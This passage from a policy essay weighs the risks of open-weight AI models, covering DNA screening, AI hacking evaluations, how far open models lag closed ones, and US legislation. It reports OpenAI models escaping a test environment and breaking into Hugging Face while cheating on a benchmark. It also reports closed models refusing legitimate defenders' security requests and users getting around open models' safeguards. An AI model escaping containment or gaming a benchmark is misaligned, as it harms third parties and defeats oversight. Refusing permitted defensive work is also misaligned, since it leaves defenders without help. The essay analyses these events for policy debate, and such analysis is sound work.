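One alternative to banning open release is for developers to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but the knowledge stays in its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering the data can give open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering, because a person who removes the refusals cannot recover knowledge the model never learned.

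Filtering addresses the weakness that the MIT exercise exposed, but a user could still give a filtered model a dangerous paper to explain. The virology task in which everyone received the key paper shows how much the right document can help. Filtering may also make a model less useful to legitimate virologists, and it doesn't change models that people have already downloaded.

The other option is for suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, one of the precautions in the expert survey described earlier. Screening protects against people who use open models, closed models or no AI at all. It also controls access to materials, which are a real obstacle according to the free-availability argument.

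DNA suppliers' screening also has weaknesses. Reflection AI tested whether models could design orders that would get past screening software, and had other AI models grade the attempts. Kimi K3 averaged 46.2% and Beam 27.9%. The test covered only ten sequences and involved no real orders, so it does not show that a company would have sent the DNA. But it suggests suppliers will have to improve their checks as models improve.

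US rules on DNA screening also have gaps, as the American physician Céline Gounder points out in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). She discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for potentially dangerous research. Anthropic chose to block these uses, but Gounder argues that no legal safeguard required it to. If the scientists had been running an open model on their own computers, a check on their DNA orders might have been the first chance to stop them.

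## Do open models make cyberattacks worse, and would restricting them help?

A cyberattack needs no laboratory or virus samples, so no supplier can check an order and stop it. Attackers can also fail many times with little consequence. Researchers can test hacking skill directly on real software and simulated networks, and their results changed quickly in 2026.

### Mythos and the sceptics

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was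 the first model to complete a 32-step attack on this range, which it did in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISLE, a security start-up, reported that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the software flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. But the models examined code that people already knew was flawed. Finding a flaw in the first place is much harder, because a model has to search a whole program and dismiss many passages that look suspicious but are harmless. AISLE's result therefore doesn't show that Anthropic was exaggerating, as sceptics thought, or that withholding Mythos would protect very little.

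In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, since an attacker needs both. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models because they looked at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

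The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, got only one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview mainly improved on them by producing fewer false alarms and judging severity better. AISLE's scepticism therefore has some merit for finding flaws, but much less for exploiting them.

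### The December tests

By December, AISI needed a harder range, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

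The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The results therefore don't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-defended company.

All three models are closed, but users of an open model can remove its safeguards, so a test without safeguards is a fairly realistic guide to what an equally capable open model would do for an attacker. The test's lack of defenders is a bigger weakness, because real security teams can notice an intruder and respond. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless said that organisations must reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

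### How far behind are open models?

Three analyses estimate how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) uses the institute's own hacking tests. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) uses Epoch AI's cyber index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general ability.

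| Measure | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, general ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

The GLM and Kimi models are Chinese, and Ergo is American. Raschka measured each lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to 3 December 2026, so the lag grows every day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

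Open models seem to be further behind on hacking than they are in general, although the estimates cover different models and dates. AISI found that the cyber gap was six to ten months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed. It considers its results from cyber ranges weaker evidence than those from its short tasks, because it used only a few ranges and could not tell why a model stalled. GLM-5.2, for example, might have lacked hacking skill or been unable to keep a long task on track.

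Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI put the cost of a long run on a range at about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far on the range, but an attacker could afford many more attempts with it.

*AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of what an open model can do. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. A criminal would still have had to find victims and avoid detection.

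### Have criminals used them?

There is little public evidence that criminals have used open-weight models in serious attacks. ThreatCluster's *Open-Weight AI Model GLM-5.2 Sparks Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), a weak source that collects other outlets' reports, says users of Russian-language hacker forums were sharing ways around GLM-5.2's safeguards within days of its release. That shows interest from likely criminals, but not a successful attack. The lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring, because investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer.

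Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, has made a more testable version of Reddy's argument that no disaster has followed. In an article he later quoted in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open model in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and he saw little public evidence of change more than a month after its release. Unlike Reddy, Lambert quotes some of the predictions he has in mind, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin's warning that Mythos in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster".

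A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which some people called "Black October", followed a few weeks later. Lambert still largely held his view but admitted he was "nervous about it". He now expected a costly change in how companies maintain software, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for it. The disclosures don't show that open models caused more attacks, since defenders may have found many of the flaws before criminals did.

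GLM-5.3 may also be a poor test of what an open Mythos would have done. Its developer, Z.ai, announced the model in mid-August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later. Counting back Lee and Barry's six to seven months from the planned release gives late January to late February, and even counting from their October article gives only March or April. By their measure, GLM-5.3 was probably weaker than Mythos Preview, or at best close to it.

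### The case for restriction

The main argument for restricting open models is that publishing weights is irreversible, so a developer could not fix an open model the way Microsoft fixed its image tool. AISI points out that the developer also can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same argument in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

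Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone modifies them. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI also had little trouble getting past safeguards when it tested open models.

The release of an open model cannot be undone, which is a good reason for caution beforehand but does not show how much harm the release would do. Releasing a weak model may matter very little. The case for caution becomes stronger as models improve, and the Zero Energy results suggest that they are improving fast.

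A developer can also delay the release of a model's weights rather than cancel it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai ran safety tests with vetted security partners during the delay, then released the weights under a permissive licence. The delay gave defenders some warning, but two weeks is very little time for organisations to fix their software.

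### The case for leaving them open

Defenders need capable models too, and closed ones sometimes refuse to help them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face turned to the open model GLM-5.2 after closed models failed to help it defend itself. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts this and says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its writer's security requests.

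Nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in was not misuse as defined here. But it shows that keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee control over it.

These two cases don't prove that defenders need open models in particular. Anthropic and OpenAI let registered organisations use their most capable hacking models, which may be enough for a large bank or software company. A small company or volunteer project might find it harder to qualify, and an organisation handling sensitive data might not want to send that data to an outside service. AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of open models.

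Registration also lets a few companies decide who counts as a legitimate defender, and those companies have a commercial reason to dislike free competitors. Lawfare cites an Axios report in which an anonymous source claims that every few months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration to ban open models. One anonymous source is weak evidence of lobbying, but the companies have a conflict of interest either way. Supporters of openness also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and several other supporters build products on those models.

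Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, takes the danger seriously but doubts that denying access is enough. He argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the debate has to move beyond keeping the best models from attackers. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) likewise thinks that freely available models have made the question of who should get Mythos obsolete.

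### What a lag of a few months is worth

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, their developers can limit who uses it, and software companies can search their code for flaws and fix them. Other organisations can install updates faster, replace systems they can no longer update, and improve their basic security. The National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to take these steps and to use AI in their defences.

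The Firefox experiment shows why finding flaws early is not enough. Attackers can learn from a public fix how to exploit the flaw before users receive the update, so software companies have to deliver updates quickly. Six months may be long enough for a browser maker to speed up its updates, but it is probably too short for an organisation that depends on old equipment and has few technical staff.

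The lag also weakens the case for a national ban. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of the best American one in December 2026. If the United States stopped its own companies from publishing weights, foreign attackers could still download the stronger Chinese models. If it banned Chinese models at home, criminals would keep using them after law-abiding companies stopped. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told CNBC in remarks carried by Slashdot that banning China's open models is ultimately impossible, though the government could keep them out of its own agencies and contractors. Reddy makes a different argument, that the United States would lose its lead if its models were closed.

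The US government might be able to lengthen the lag without banning anything. US officials have accused Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers, a practice called distillation. If distillation is a major reason for China's progress, preventing it could slow the release of dangerous open models. But Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubts that distillation can explain the performance of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

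Open models are not safe just because a ban would be futile. If they remain six to seven months behind closed models at hacking, an open model could match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027, and its users could remove the safeguards that OpenAI's customers face. This is an extrapolation, and AISI warns that its past measurements cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps. Still, closed models' results are the best available indication of what attackers may soon be able to download.

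### What lawmakers have proposed

Few of the main proposals would have banned open models outright. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic risks and be able to shut their models down. Its final version applied the shutdown requirement only to copies the developer controlled. Advocates of open models still feared that developers would be liable for what other people did with modified copies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it focused on a model's size and cost instead of how people used it.

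In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that advises the president, reviewed open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Since then, the evidence on hacking has changed more than the evidence on biological weapons.

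Later bills in Congress took several approaches:

- A bill covered by Biometric Update in October 2025 would require developers of the most powerful models to take part in a federal evaluation programme. Releasing a model without complying, including as open source, would cost at least $1 million a day.
- In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga proposed possible sanctions on Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The target was copying, not open release.
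- The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, as described in Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

A shutdown requirement that covered every copy could amount to a ban on the most advanced open models, since a developer cannot shut down a model on someone else's computer. Limiting the requirement to copies the developer controls, as SB 1047 did, would avoid this but leave downloaded copies running.

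The Trump administration was also reportedly reviving the idea of an outright ban on Chinese models. On 24 July 2026, four days after those reports, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). They also argued that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

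Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Deepak Gupta's *Anthropic Finally Answered the Open Weights Letter*. By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) from Mozilla, which had signed the letter.

Neither Reddy nor her company, Abacus.AI, was among the 25 original signatories listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The list later grew to more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, before Microsoft stopped adding names. Abacus.AI may have joined in that period, so its absence from the first list is weak evidence of Reddy's view of the letter.
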